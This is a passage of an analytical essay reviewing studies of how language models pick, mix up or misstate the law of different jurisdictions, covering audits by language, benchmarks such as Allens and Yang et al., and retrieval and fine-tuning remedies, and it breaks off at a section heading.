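Four of the seven models came from American developers and three from Chinese ones. Each model answered every prompt under three conditions with different system prompts, the instructions a developer puts before the user's message. One condition had no added system prompt, another had an instruction to be helpful and concise, and the third had an instruction to give only the single best answer. This produced 2,520 responses, one for each combination of prompt, language, model and condition.

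A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written which response, labelled each one by the jurisdiction it mainly relied on:

- **US, China or Other:** the response uses one jurisdiction's framework, either by naming it or by mentioning something specific to it, such as the IRS, the American tax agency.
- **Multiple:** it names two or more jurisdictions and does not settle on one.
- **Generic:** it stays with general principles, so a reader cannot infer a jurisdiction.
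- **None:** it refuses or goes off topic, which hardly ever happened.

A second coder independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 125. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly, was 0.78 for the full set of labels and 0.72 for whether a response used a single jurisdiction at all. About half the responses did, so a kappa of 0.72 means the coders disagreed on this question about 21 times, which would account for most of the 25 disagreements. They seem to have had more trouble deciding whether a general answer had become specific to one country than telling American answers from Chinese ones.

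### What the models assumed

The table combines the published percentages for the American and Chinese models. Each row covers 420 responses.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
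| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts used a US framework and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts used a Chinese one. Without an added system prompt, most English responses compared countries or stayed generic, but half of the Chinese responses still used Chinese law.

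The single-answer instruction also had different effects in the two languages. In English, it mostly replaced comparisons and generic answers with American law. In Chinese, the share of answers using Chinese law barely changed overall, but among the Chinese developers' models it fell from 61.7% to 46.1%, while the share of generic answers rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. Wang and Suresh describe this condition as a test of which country a model commits to, a description that fits the English results better than the Chinese ones.

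To measure the effect of language, they calculated two gaps. The China gap is the percentage of Chinese-language responses that use a Chinese framework minus the percentage of English-language responses that do. The US gap is the percentage of English-language responses that use an American framework minus the percentage of Chinese-language responses that do. The brackets show 95% intervals, which come from recalculating the gaps 5,000 times on random resamples of the models and prompts.

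| Developers | System prompt | China gap (points) | US gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | None added | 42.5 [17.1, 65.0] | 28.3 [17.1, 40.4] |
| American | Helpful | 44.6 [15.0, 70.8] | 28.7 [10.8, 47.5] |
| American | Single answer | 57.9 [20.4, 84.6] | 69.6 [55.8, 81.7] |
| Chinese | None added | 53.9 [42.2, 66.1] | 15.0 [5.6, 24.4] |
| Chinese | Helpful | 44.4 [27.2, 60.6] | 17.2 [8.3, 27.2] |
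| Chinese | Single answer | 45.6 [18.9, 75.0] | 75.6 [66.7, 84.4] |

Many of the intervals are wide, as expected with only three or four models in each group, but none includes zero. Leaving out any one subject area changed the gaps by no more than about five points, so the pattern does not depend on tax law or any other single area.

It also appears in every model. The next table shows how often each model used the law of its developer's own country, with the three conditions combined.

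| Model | Law counted | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | 43.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 25.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 53.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | US | 49.4% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | China | 6.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | China | 0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | China | 3.3% | 68.3% |

The models did not simply favour their developers' home country. GPT-5.4 never used American law in 180 responses to prompts in Chinese, and Qwen3-8B never used Chinese law to answer one in English.

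### Is language a reasonable clue?

The models' assumptions could be defended as sensible guesses. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one also contains the name of an appeal procedure from a mainland Chinese statute. English is an official language in dozens of countries, so it is much weaker evidence of where a user lives. On this view, a model should assume China from a Chinese prompt more readily than it assumes the United States from an English one, and the models did so when no system prompt was added.

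A guess that is right for most users can still be wrong for those who most need help. An immigrant in California who asks about overtime in Chinese needs Californian law, and may not know it well enough to notice if the answer describes Chinese law. People who speak their country's majority language can also get the wrong country's law. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers.

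The researchers do not claim that language alone causes the difference. The translated prompts may carry different associations, the training text and human feedback may favour certain countries, and companies may add hidden instructions to models they run on their own servers. Hidden instructions cannot fully explain the difference, because the researchers found the same pattern when they ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own machines.

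The audit is also limited to two languages, and its prompts are much shorter than a real conversation, in which a user might mention a city or an employer. Wang and Suresh collected only one response for each combination, with little randomness in word choice, so their results cannot show whether a model would switch between countries if asked the same question 100 times.

### What the labels cannot show

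In the audit, models selected one legal system rather than merging several. The danger is that a user who lives elsewhere gets an answer for the wrong jurisdiction, which Wang and Suresh call "institutional-framework misselection risk".

The models may still have blended doctrines, because the annotator recorded which framework a response mainly used, not whether its rules were correct. Suppose a response to the prompt on freedom of expression said that courts apply strict scrutiny, "subject to the state's margin of appreciation". It names no country, so it doesn't qualify as "Multiple", and its terms are too specific for "Generic". The annotator would probably have labelled it "US", and it would have been counted in the American total with no record of the blend.

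The generic responses are harder to interpret. They make up about a third of the total, 844 out of 2,520. Many must be harmless, like the example in the annotation guide, which says that most countries tax income progressively, with brackets and deductions. That is a description of many laws and does not state a rule for anyone to apply. A more troubling response to the prompt on expression would be:

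> "Governments may restrict speech only for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. Speech that incites hatred is unprotected only if it is likely to cause imminent violence."

The first sentence is close to European law, and the second takes its imminence requirement from *Brandenburg*. An annotator looking for named countries or institutions would find none and could reasonably choose "Generic". If the user applied the answer to a prosecution in Belgium, she would be relying on a rule that blends European and American law.

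A generic answer can also present one country's law as everyone's. In response to "Procedural protections in criminal investigations", a model might output that courts exclude evidence the police obtained illegally. Justice Scalia pointed out in *Roper* that most countries do not share the American version of that rule. A user in one of those countries would get an answer for the wrong jurisdiction, without the American label that might have warned her.

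I would look first at the Chinese responses to the single-answer instruction, where comparisons almost disappeared and generic answers became more common. A model that would otherwise have compared several countries may have combined their rules into one, or it may just as well have given vague principles instead. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

Someone with legal training could reread the responses to check whether the generic answers merge rules from different jurisdictions. For each generic answer, she would list the conditions it states and look for a jurisdiction whose law contains all of them. If she found none, the answer might contain a merged rule. The first ten prompts, on rights and the rule of law, produced 420 responses of all kinds, few enough for a small team to read.

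### Foreign terms in court filings

Courts have begun to see AI-generated text in filings, but there is little evidence of foreign law in it. In the Irish High Court case *Reddan v an Bord Pleanála* (2025), David Reddan, who represented himself, sought leave to challenge planning permission for a roof over six driving bays at Nenagh Golf Club. He was a member of the club and owned land next to its practice ground. Mr Justice Nolan refused him leave on all nine of his grounds.

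According to William Fry's *AI in Litigation*, Reddan described an architect's statement as "subordination to perjury" in one of his grounds. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Beware of Use of AI in Legal Proceedings* reports that the judge called the term "not familiar in Irish jurisprudence" and suggested that it was Scottish or American. Reddan said he had found the term through online research, but the judge thought it had "all the hallmarks of ChatGPT, or some similar AI tool".

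The judge therefore inferred the use of AI, which Reddan had not admitted. The phrase's foreign origin is also uncertain. It looks like a garbled form of "subornation of perjury", a common-law term for getting someone to lie under oath, and a person could make that mistake as easily as a chatbot. The judge criticised Reddan for alleging a crime without strong evidence, and did not find that Reddan had combined Irish law with a foreign rule.

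A British tax case contains a clearer trace of American text. Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal* reports that a taxpayer, Mrs Harber, relied on nine cases that did not exist. Six of them used the American spelling "favor". This suggests that the model drew on American writing when it invented British cases, but it doesn't show that the model used American legal rules.

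The Irish law firm Philip Lee warns that a neat AI-generated formulation may borrow another jurisdiction's language without accounting for differences in the law. This nearly describes blending, but *Reddan* is the only case the firm discusses that involves unfamiliar legal language. The firm also discusses *Guerin v O'Doherty* (2026), where the problem was authorities that did not exist or did not support the argument.

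The lack of cases does not show that blending is rare. A search for fabricated cases would not find a blended rule, and a judge who noticed one might call it a bad argument.

### Asking for the place

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model follow the jurisdiction the user names. If she has named none and the answer depends on it, the model should ask where she is. If it has to answer before it knows, it should briefly outline how several jurisdictions differ or state at the start which country's law it is assuming. They acknowledge that constant questions would annoy people and that long comparisons are hard to read. They did not test any of these remedies with users. Their audit also does not show how often models already ask for the user's location, because its labels have no category for such responses.

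Asking for the user's location is the most direct remedy for a wrong-jurisdiction answer. Stating the assumed country also helps, because a user in Toronto who reads "under US federal law" knows to ask again. Neither step would expose a blended rule, since an answer headed "US law" could still contain a European condition. A short comparison of several countries' laws can also introduce binding errors. Because Wang and Suresh never told the models which country applied, their audit doesn't show whether the models would have stated that country's law correctly if told.

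## Whether naming the jurisdiction restores the right rule

In April 2025 the Australian law firm Allens (2025) put 30 legal questions to a group of chatbots, and 23 of its senior lawyers graded the answers. Every prompt told the model it was an experienced Australian lawyer and asked for an answer "applying Australian law", so the models did not have to guess the country, unlike those in Wang and Suresh's audit. One question asked how a court would interpret a patent claim in light of later advances in gene editing, and how to decide whether a particular organism fell within the patent. Nearly all the answers, from every model, brought in the "doctrine of equivalents".

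The doctrine of equivalents lets a patent owner sue over a product that falls outside the literal words of the patent but does essentially the same thing in the same way. The United States and the United Kingdom recognize it, but Australia does not. Australian judges read the words of a patent claim in light of their purpose but do not extend protection beyond them.

One answer, from GPT-4o with web search off, correctly stated that the doctrine is not Australian law but used it anyway, claiming without a citation that a Canadian case on the subject "has influenced Australian jurisprudence". Some other answers cited nonexistent Australian cases.

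The GPT-4o answer comes close to a documented case of blending. It presents the imported doctrine as an authorised borrowing, which is plausible because Australian judges do read foreign decisions. But the borrowing would be authorised only if an Australian court had adopted the doctrine, and the answer named no court that had. The other answers were also blends if they set out the Australian approach and then added protection for equivalents. Any that applied the American test throughout took their rule from the wrong jurisdiction. Allens reports only that the answers referred to the doctrine "in some way", so a few may have mentioned it in passing.

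Allens put each question three times to six models, one of them tested both with and without web search, for 21 answers per question. Random mistakes would have varied more than these did. If the models had merely been unsure which country's law applied, naming the country in the prompt should have fixed the error. A better explanation is that more common American text overshadowed the correct rule, or that the models learned one concept of patent scope from several countries at once.

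### How far the Australian results go

Allens also describes a contract question that was set in Parramatta, New South Wales. Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on the Clicklaw Wikibook, a crowd-sourced Canadian legal guide with no authority in Australia or England. Its only primary source was an English case from 1962. English cases can be persuasive in Australian courts, so a grader should not mark the citation wrong just because the case is foreign.

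On other questions, naming Australia was enough to get the right rule. Gemini 1.5, one of the oldest models in the test, got full marks for an answer about company directors' liability after a cyber attack, and it cited the right sections of the Australian Corporations Act. Allens attributes this to how much people have written about the subject online.

Allens lists "cross-jurisdiction infection" among its main conclusions but does not count how often it happened. Its averages are hard to use because it gives Gemini 1.5's citation score as 1.19 out of 3 in one place and 0.64 in another. The firm expects more references to Australian law in the prompt to correct some of the cross-jurisdiction errors, but has not tested this.

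All of these models are now old. Allens noted that Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 came out too late to include. *Breakthroughs and pitfalls* (Stiel, Chen and Tridgell, 2025) describes the benchmark as annual, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The patent question would be easy to repeat, since an Australian patent lawyer could probably grade three answers from each current model in a day.

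### Importing a rule or not knowing one

When a model gives the wrong rule for a named place, it may have applied a foreign rule, or it may have guessed because it had learned too little about the local law. *Place Matters* shows how hard it is to tell which. The researchers took 100 problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from a legal advice forum and removed anything that revealed the location. They told three models from late 2024 that each problem arose in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked them to answer the question, cite a provision and summarise it. They sampled every question ten times and kept the most frequent response, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the provisions.

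| Place named | Responses with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The column for major errors is more useful, because a minor error could be as small as citing the wrong subsection. For example, one Los Angeles response gave the correct 21-day deadline for returning a tenant's deposit but cited subsection (g) instead of (h).

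Naming the city led the models to the right set of laws. Only 0.5% of responses cited a law that did not exist, and the laws that models cited most often for each city do apply there. The errors were usually in what the models said those laws contain. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and never summarised it accurately. They did better on the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole of Australia, with errors in 39% of responses. The researchers suggest that models see less text about the laws of smaller jurisdictions. The organisation of the law may matter too. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, and the Los Angeles responses cited only 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London, so the models had fewer laws to confuse.

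The lawyers did not record where the wrong content came from. If a response had attributed California's 21-day deadline to a section of the New South Wales Act, they would have counted it the same as a deadline the model had made up. Someone could recheck the 32 tenancy summaries against Californian and English law. If the wrong deadlines and notice periods matched those laws more often than expected by chance, the models were probably taking rules from other jurisdictions.

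*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) reports a check of this kind, comparing the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The two laws cover similar ground and the GDPR is far better known, so models should be likely to import GDPR rules into answers about the Saudi law. Alrajeh wrote 60 questions about each law, in Arabic and English, and put them to three freely available models in July 2026. The table gives the results for questions asking which article governs a subject.

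| Model | Correct article, GDPR | Correct article, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% |

The language of the question made little difference when the prompt named the law, but it had a large effect in Wang and Suresh's audit, where the prompts named no country. Naming the law therefore probably stops a model from inferring the country from the language, but it did not supply the missing knowledge of Saudi law.

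The models' wrong answers about Saudi law look more like ignorance than borrowing from European law. Some of Alrajeh's questions asked for the Saudi article on a right that the Saudi law does not contain, such as the right to take one's data to another company, which is in Article 20 of the GDPR. The models were allowed to answer that no such article existed. Alrajeh found no GDPR article number in any of 15 relevant responses. When the models were wrong, they usually cited another article of the Saudi law, often one near the correct article. They also cited a few articles repeatedly, including Article 13, which they wrongly cited twelve times.

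Article numbers are only a weak test of importing, though. Even if models carried over the European number 18% of the time, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in twenty. A model can also give a Saudi number while describing a European rule. The trap questions cannot detect this because they assume that the European right exists in Saudi law, so a model that replied "Article 13" accepted an assumption that the question had introduced.

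The same problem affects the questions about deadlines. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report a data breach. Saudi Arabia has the same deadline, but sets it in implementing regulations rather than in the law itself. When Alrajeh asked which article of the law set deadlines like this one, the models named an article in six of nine responses. Those answers may have drawn on European law, on the Saudi regulations or on no particular source. An open question such as "What rights does Saudi law give people over their data?" would be better, because a researcher could then count the European rights that appeared without prompting.

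Usage limits reduced the study to 372 of the 720 responses Alrajeh had planned, including 55 of the 240 planned from Gemini. The gap in results between the two laws is too large for the missing responses to explain.

### Three jurisdictions at once

Yang and colleagues tested whether models can keep several countries' laws apart when the facts are the same. They chose 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, and recorded the Chinese, Californian and German rule on each, with its legal sources. They wrote seven sets of facts for each issue, without words that would reveal the country. This produced 385 sets of facts and 6,149 multiple-choice items, of which a fifth served as the test.

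In the first of three tasks, the question names one jurisdiction and the model has to choose the right conclusion. In the second, every option lists a conclusion for each of the three jurisdictions, and the model has to choose the correct combination. In the third, the model has to match each jurisdiction to a conclusion from a pool.

GPT-5.6 scored 99.6% when the question named one jurisdiction and 43.7% when it had to match all three. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 98.3% and 86.9%. There are reasons to doubt both that naming a single jurisdiction almost always produces the right rule and that models lose track when they have to handle three, although the scores suggest both.

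The high scores for one jurisdiction are partly due to how Yang and colleagues selected the items. One model wrote them, and three others (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) answered them without seeing the key. The researchers kept an item only if all three models agreed on the answer and cited acceptable sources. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining items. This is a reasonable way to remove faulty questions, but it also removes sound questions that models get wrong, including any on which a model had merged two rules. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then took a test that excluded the questions their predecessors got wrong. The filter doesn't fully explain the high scores, because Llama 3.3 70B, an older model unrelated to any of the three, still scored 96.1%. The questions were probably fairly easy as well.

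Choosing the right combination is easier than it sounds, because a model that has learned the Chinese and Californian conclusions can often eliminate every option but one. Qwen3-8B, a small model, chose the right combination 89.2% of the time, though it answered only 57.1% of the German questions correctly in the first task. Each right combination contains the right German conclusion, so the options must have helped.

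### What GPT-5.6 got wrong

When GPT-5.6 matched one jurisdiction correctly, it usually matched all three. It matched China in 47.6% of items, California in 46.6% and Germany in 50.7%, and it matched all three in 43.7%. If its errors had been independent, it would have matched all three in only about 11% of items (0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507). If it had been confusing countries, it should often have got only part of an item right, because a model that swaps the Californian and German conclusions, for example, still has China right.

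If the published percentages all cover the same items, GPT-5.6 got all three countries wrong on at least 42 of every 100 items. It made 144.9 correct matches per 100 items (47.6 + 46.6 + 50.7). The 43.7 fully correct items account for 131.1 of these, which leaves 13.8 correct matches across the other 56.3 items, or about 0.25 per item.

Its citations give a second clue. Yang and colleagues score them from 0 to 100 with Citation-F1, which rewards citing the right sources and penalises leaving them out or adding wrong ones. They also report a combined measure, Grounded Joint, that counts an item's citation score only if the answer is right:

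> Grounded Joint = average over all items of (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × citation score

Dividing this by the share of correct answers gives the average citation score on the items a model got right. For GPT-5.6 in the matching task, that is 16.0 ÷ 0.437, or about 37. Its score over all items was 18.7, so on the failed items it averaged (18.7 − 16.0) ÷ 0.563, or about 5. The same calculation for other models gives this table:

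| Model | One jurisdiction named | All three matched | Correct matches per failed item, out of 3 | Citation score, correct items | Citation score, failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% | 0.25 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 40.5% | 0.19 | 53 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 30.4% | 0.60 | 47 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% | 1.67 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 71.8% | 1.72 | 48 | 48 |
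| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 62.7% | 1.62 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 27.6% | 1.43 | 29 | 25 |

A model that had learned three rules but attached them to the wrong countries would still tend to cite the right codes. Claude, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 tended to cite the right codes, and their citations were about as good on the items they failed as on those they got right. GPT-5.6 and Gemini gave almost no correct citations on the items they failed, most likely because many of their answers were missing, cut short or in a format that the scoring program could not read.

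The filter supports this explanation. Every matching item had to pass GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the successors of these three models have the fewest correct matches per failed item in the table. The three companies are unlikely to have all made their next model so much worse at telling German law from California law. The models' raw answers would settle the question, and Yang and colleagues plan to release their materials.

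The other models give a better estimate of the size of the binding gap. Some drop is unavoidable because a model has to get all three jurisdictions right at once. Multiplying Claude's scores on the three single-jurisdiction sets gives about 95%, but it matched all three in 87% of items. The corresponding figures are 94% and 72% for Qwen3.7-Max, and 94% and 63% for GLM-5.2. The matching task also relies more on facts that the three laws treat differently, so it may be harder for reasons unrelated to binding.

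Even Claude's errors were mostly not swaps of two countries' conclusions. A swap leaves one correct match, but Claude averaged 1.67 correct matches on the items it failed, so it got only one country wrong in at least two thirds of them. It may have given that country another country's conclusion, which would be a binding error, or chosen one of the false conclusions in the pool, which would not.

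Some mismatches would also do little harm. In the example of the teenager's online membership, the contract depends on a parent's approval under both the Chinese and German conclusions. A model that swapped them would fail the item but give parents in both countries much the same advice.

None of the three tasks can reveal a merged rule. Their false options reverse an outcome, swap countries' rules, overgeneralise or confuse citations. Yang and colleagues did not design any to combine parts of two rules, so a model with a merged rule must choose the closest option, which might be the right one. Adding options that blend two rules would help, although it is easier to recognise a bad rule in a list than to avoid writing one. If Allens had used multiple choice for its patent question, GPT-4o could have picked "the doctrine is not part of Australian law" and scored full marks.

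### Several US states in one answer

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) used free-text answers but covered only American law. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers from four AI products and a group of practising lawyers to 200 research questions. The products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Only ChatGPT did equally well on both kinds of question.

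One of the 14 questions asked for a survey of all 50 states, and everyone struggled with it. Counsel Stack timed out. Alexi summarised a secondary source instead of looking up each state's law, so its answer was incomplete. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but cited too few authoritative sources. These are research failures, and Vals AI does not report that any product merged the states' rules. One question is also too little evidence to judge 50-state surveys in general.

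The study's questions told the products which jurisdiction's law to search, but Vals AI discovered too late that one question named the wrong jurisdiction. It dropped that question from its scores. The lawyers and three of the four products had detected the error and answered under the correct law. This suggests that some products check a stated jurisdiction against the rest of the question.

### Putting the law in the prompt

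If naming the law is not enough, a developer can supply its text. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, tested this with section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which punishes incitement to hatred. They asked four models from 2024 whether each of 150 German posts was punishable. The posts came from an earlier study that Zufall and Zesch had co-written, and were invented to resemble real hate speech.

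The prompts supplied law from different levels of the German system. Some cited or quoted Article 5(1) of the constitution, which protects free expression, and others cited or quoted section 130. Another set split the question into the steps a lawyer would follow. The model first had to decide whether the post targeted a protected group, and then whether it incited hatred, called for violence or violated human dignity through insults. The most detailed prompts added definitions from German court decisions, examples, or both.

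The table shows how well each model agreed with legal experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement.

| Law in the prompt | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1), cited only | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Article 5(1), full text | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Section 130, cited only | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Section 130, full text | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
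| Stages | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Stages and court definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Stages, definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Including the full text of section 130 did not improve any model's score. Adding court definitions to the stages improved all four models' scores, which makes sense because the statute does not define "incites hatred". Examples had mixed effects, partly because models often refused to answer when the prompt contained more hate speech. No model scored above 0.41, while laypeople who followed the stages with definitions scored 0.48 and legal experts 0.79.

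The researchers also asked two of the models about the wrong sections of the code. Section 123 covers trespass, section 120 covers freeing prisoners, and section 1000 does not exist. No post could be a crime under any of these, so a model that answered correctly would always say no, and its agreement with the experts' labels for section 130, which covers incitement, would be about zero. But Command R+ scored 0.41 when the prompt cited section 1000 and 0.52 when it cited section 120 or 123. The 0.52 was higher than its score when the prompt cited section 130.

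Command R+ was apparently judging whether a post was hateful, whatever section the prompt named. It mostly stopped doing this when given the text of the irrelevant real sections, and its scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.07. Qwen 2 improved much less and still scored between 0.16 and 0.34. Supplying a law's text can therefore stop a model from applying the law where it is plainly irrelevant, even if the text does not help with the harder cases where the law is relevant.

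This experiment shows that a legal label can have almost no effect on an answer, but it does not show that foreign law replaced German law. A model using a general idea of hate speech, learned from website rules or news stories, would produce the same scores. The one hint of a foreign source is that Command R+ and Qwen 2 identified calls for violence fairly well with definitions (0.52 and 0.68), but neither ever scored above 0.05 on incitement to hatred. German law punishes incitement to hatred even without a call for violence, while American law usually protects it, so a model that relied on American law would fail to identify it. The vagueness of the term could also explain the low scores, and laypeople also find incitement much harder to identify than calls for violence. Asking about the same posts under American law would help separate these explanations.

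Ludwig and colleagues also report that the models contradicted themselves. The researchers assumed that a post is either covered by Article 5(1) or punishable under section 130, and Command R+ broke this rule for 60% of the posts when the prompts only cited the provisions. The assumption is doubtful under German law, so some of the answers they counted as contradictions may have been correct. A hateful opinion can fall within Article 5(1) and still be punishable, because Article 5(2) allows general laws to limit the right. The researchers quoted only the first paragraph of Article 5 in their prompts. A false statement of fact can also fall outside Article 5(1) without being a crime.

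Human experts also disagree about how a given country's law applies. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, asked three people with training in law or criminology to judge 100 hateful tweets under Greek, Italian and British law. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian and 0.43 for British. One tweet called for deporting "them all" and added a hashtag about a border wall. Two of the experts saw no clear racial motive, while the third considered it prosecutable because of the political context. A model that disagrees with one expert in such a case may still have applied the right country's law.

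### Retrieval and fine-tuning

Unlike labelling sources in pre-training, retrieval doesn't require a developer to train a new model. A search program finds relevant legal texts, and an existing model receives them along with the question. Yang and colleagues built a system that identifies the jurisdiction, then searches only that jurisdiction's law, ranking texts by the words they share with the question. The system helped models choose the right answer in some settings, but it improved the combined score for answers and citations only slightly. The researchers conclude that a model must also connect each source it receives to the right country's conclusion.

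A larger commercial system did better. On 17 September 2026 OpenAI launched Astra for Law, which gives its GPT-6 Astra model a search index of American cases, statutes and regulations. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law* reports that the system passed 54% of 200 American research questions in OpenAI's own test, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. An index limited to one country's law should also keep out some foreign material, but the test does not measure this because all its questions were about the United States. A current model with web access still failed most questions in this demanding test of the world's best-documented legal system.

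Searching the open web can bring in foreign law, as happened with Gemini 2.0's Canadian guide. In the Allens test, GPT-4o did better overall with web search than without it, but on some questions the search results made its answers worse.

A search limited to the right country can still return the wrong kind of text. Alrajeh points out that retrieval will not fix the Saudi errors unless the collection records which texts are statutes, which are regulations, and which provisions the government has repealed. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on the limits of legal retrieval, makes the broader point that jurisdictions differ in how they rank authorities and in what makes an authority binding. A developer therefore cannot build a system for Germany and then just load it with Californian law. For human rights questions, the system would have to represent more than one level of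 law. A search about a British prisoner, for example, should return Strasbourg judgments, marked with the weight they carry in a British court.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on their training items with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The models' citations improved substantially and their answers stayed accurate. Some models came close to or beat much larger commercial models on the combined score.

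The improvement may not extend to other legal issues. The researchers kept all the items based on one set of facts together when they split the data, so no test question repeated the facts of a training question. But each of the 55 issues has seven sets of facts, and the rules and sources stay mostly the same across them. With a random 70/10/20 split, almost every issue in the test would also have appeared in training. A small model could therefore do well by memorising the sources for 165 rules, one for each issue in each jurisdiction. That would be useful to a company that only needed those rules. To test whether fine-tuning teaches a model to keep legal systems apart, the researchers would have to exclude whole issues from training, such as minors' contracts, and test the model on those.

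## Testing models on human rights doctrine

Researchers have tested language models on human rights mainly by asking them what is acceptable or having them argue a case. They did not design either kind of experiment to detect blended rules, but the results help in designing one that could.

### What models find acceptable

Samway and colleagues used 144 scenarios, including six for each article: a mild and a severe restriction, each in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. They used Google Translate to put the English originals into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu. The models, the newest from 2025, answered "is this action acceptable?" in a paragraph, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 (rejection) to 5 (endorsement).

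Most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average endorsement score for the same government actions was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Scores varied most between models in Zulu, from 1.74 for Claude to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B, although the Zulu translations were also the worst.

Personas had an even larger effect. In English, the average score was 3.10 points higher, out of a possible 4, when the prompt told the model to defend government authority than when it told the model to defend individual rights. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no persona and close to 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 in English when given that role, but its scores moved much more in Romanian and Chinese.

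The effect of emergencies depended on how severe the restriction was. Models accepted mild restrictions more readily in normal times than during civil unrest, whereas Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives states more latitude to restrict rights in a grave public emergency.

Two graduate students in machine learning checked GPT-4.1's scoring on 100 answers. One student's scores matched GPT-4.1's on 80% of the answers and the other's on 62%, while the two students matched each other on 56% (a kappa of 0.43). Nearly all disagreements were by one point. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as consistent as the humans at judging whether an answer approves of a policy. The check did not cover whether the answers stated the law correctly, and neither student took part as a legal expert.

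The ban on torture was among the rights that models were least willing to limit, along with the presumption of innocence and equal recognition before the law. This is encouraging, but it rests on six scenarios per language. A model that scored 1 on five of them and 4 on the sixth would average 1.5. That average looks like firm rejection, but the model could be weighing torture against other interests and approving it when the stakes are high enough.

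The mild scenarios are also a problem because the researchers' instructions required a "minor" restriction of every right, with a plausible justification, and there is no minor form of torture. A model may be right to accept treatment that falls below the legal threshold for torture, but no justification is available for treatment that reaches it. The published example for slavery raises a similar difficulty. It describes three months of compulsory community service with a stipend, housing and meals. A lawyer could approve of this without approving of slavery, because Article 4 of the European Convention does not count normal civic obligations as forced labour.

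### The correlation between two human rights texts

Samway and colleagues repeated the experiment in four languages with scenarios based on 14 articles of the European Convention, each paired with a similar article of the Universal Declaration. The average scores for the paired articles had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The more readily models limited a right in one set, the more readily they tended to limit its counterpart in the other. The estimate is rough because there are only 14 pairs, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.88.

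The researchers concluded that models respond consistently across the two frameworks. A stable disposition would produce this result, since a model that rejects censorship in one story should reject it in another. A more worrying explanation is that models ignore the legal framework, which could also lead them to blend doctrines. The experiment could not detect this because the prompts given to the tested models never name a framework. The instructions for writing the scenarios also ruled out mentioning human rights or naming the right at stake.

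The overlap between the rights may explain most of the correlation. The researchers matched the articles because they protect similar things, so any reader with consistent opinions would give the two sets similar scores. The correlation also doesn't show that the scores are equal, since it would still have been 0.66 if every score for the European Convention had been a full point higher. To test whether models respond to the framework, researchers could name each text in turn and ask what it permits in the same scenario.

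### When the answer key misstates the law

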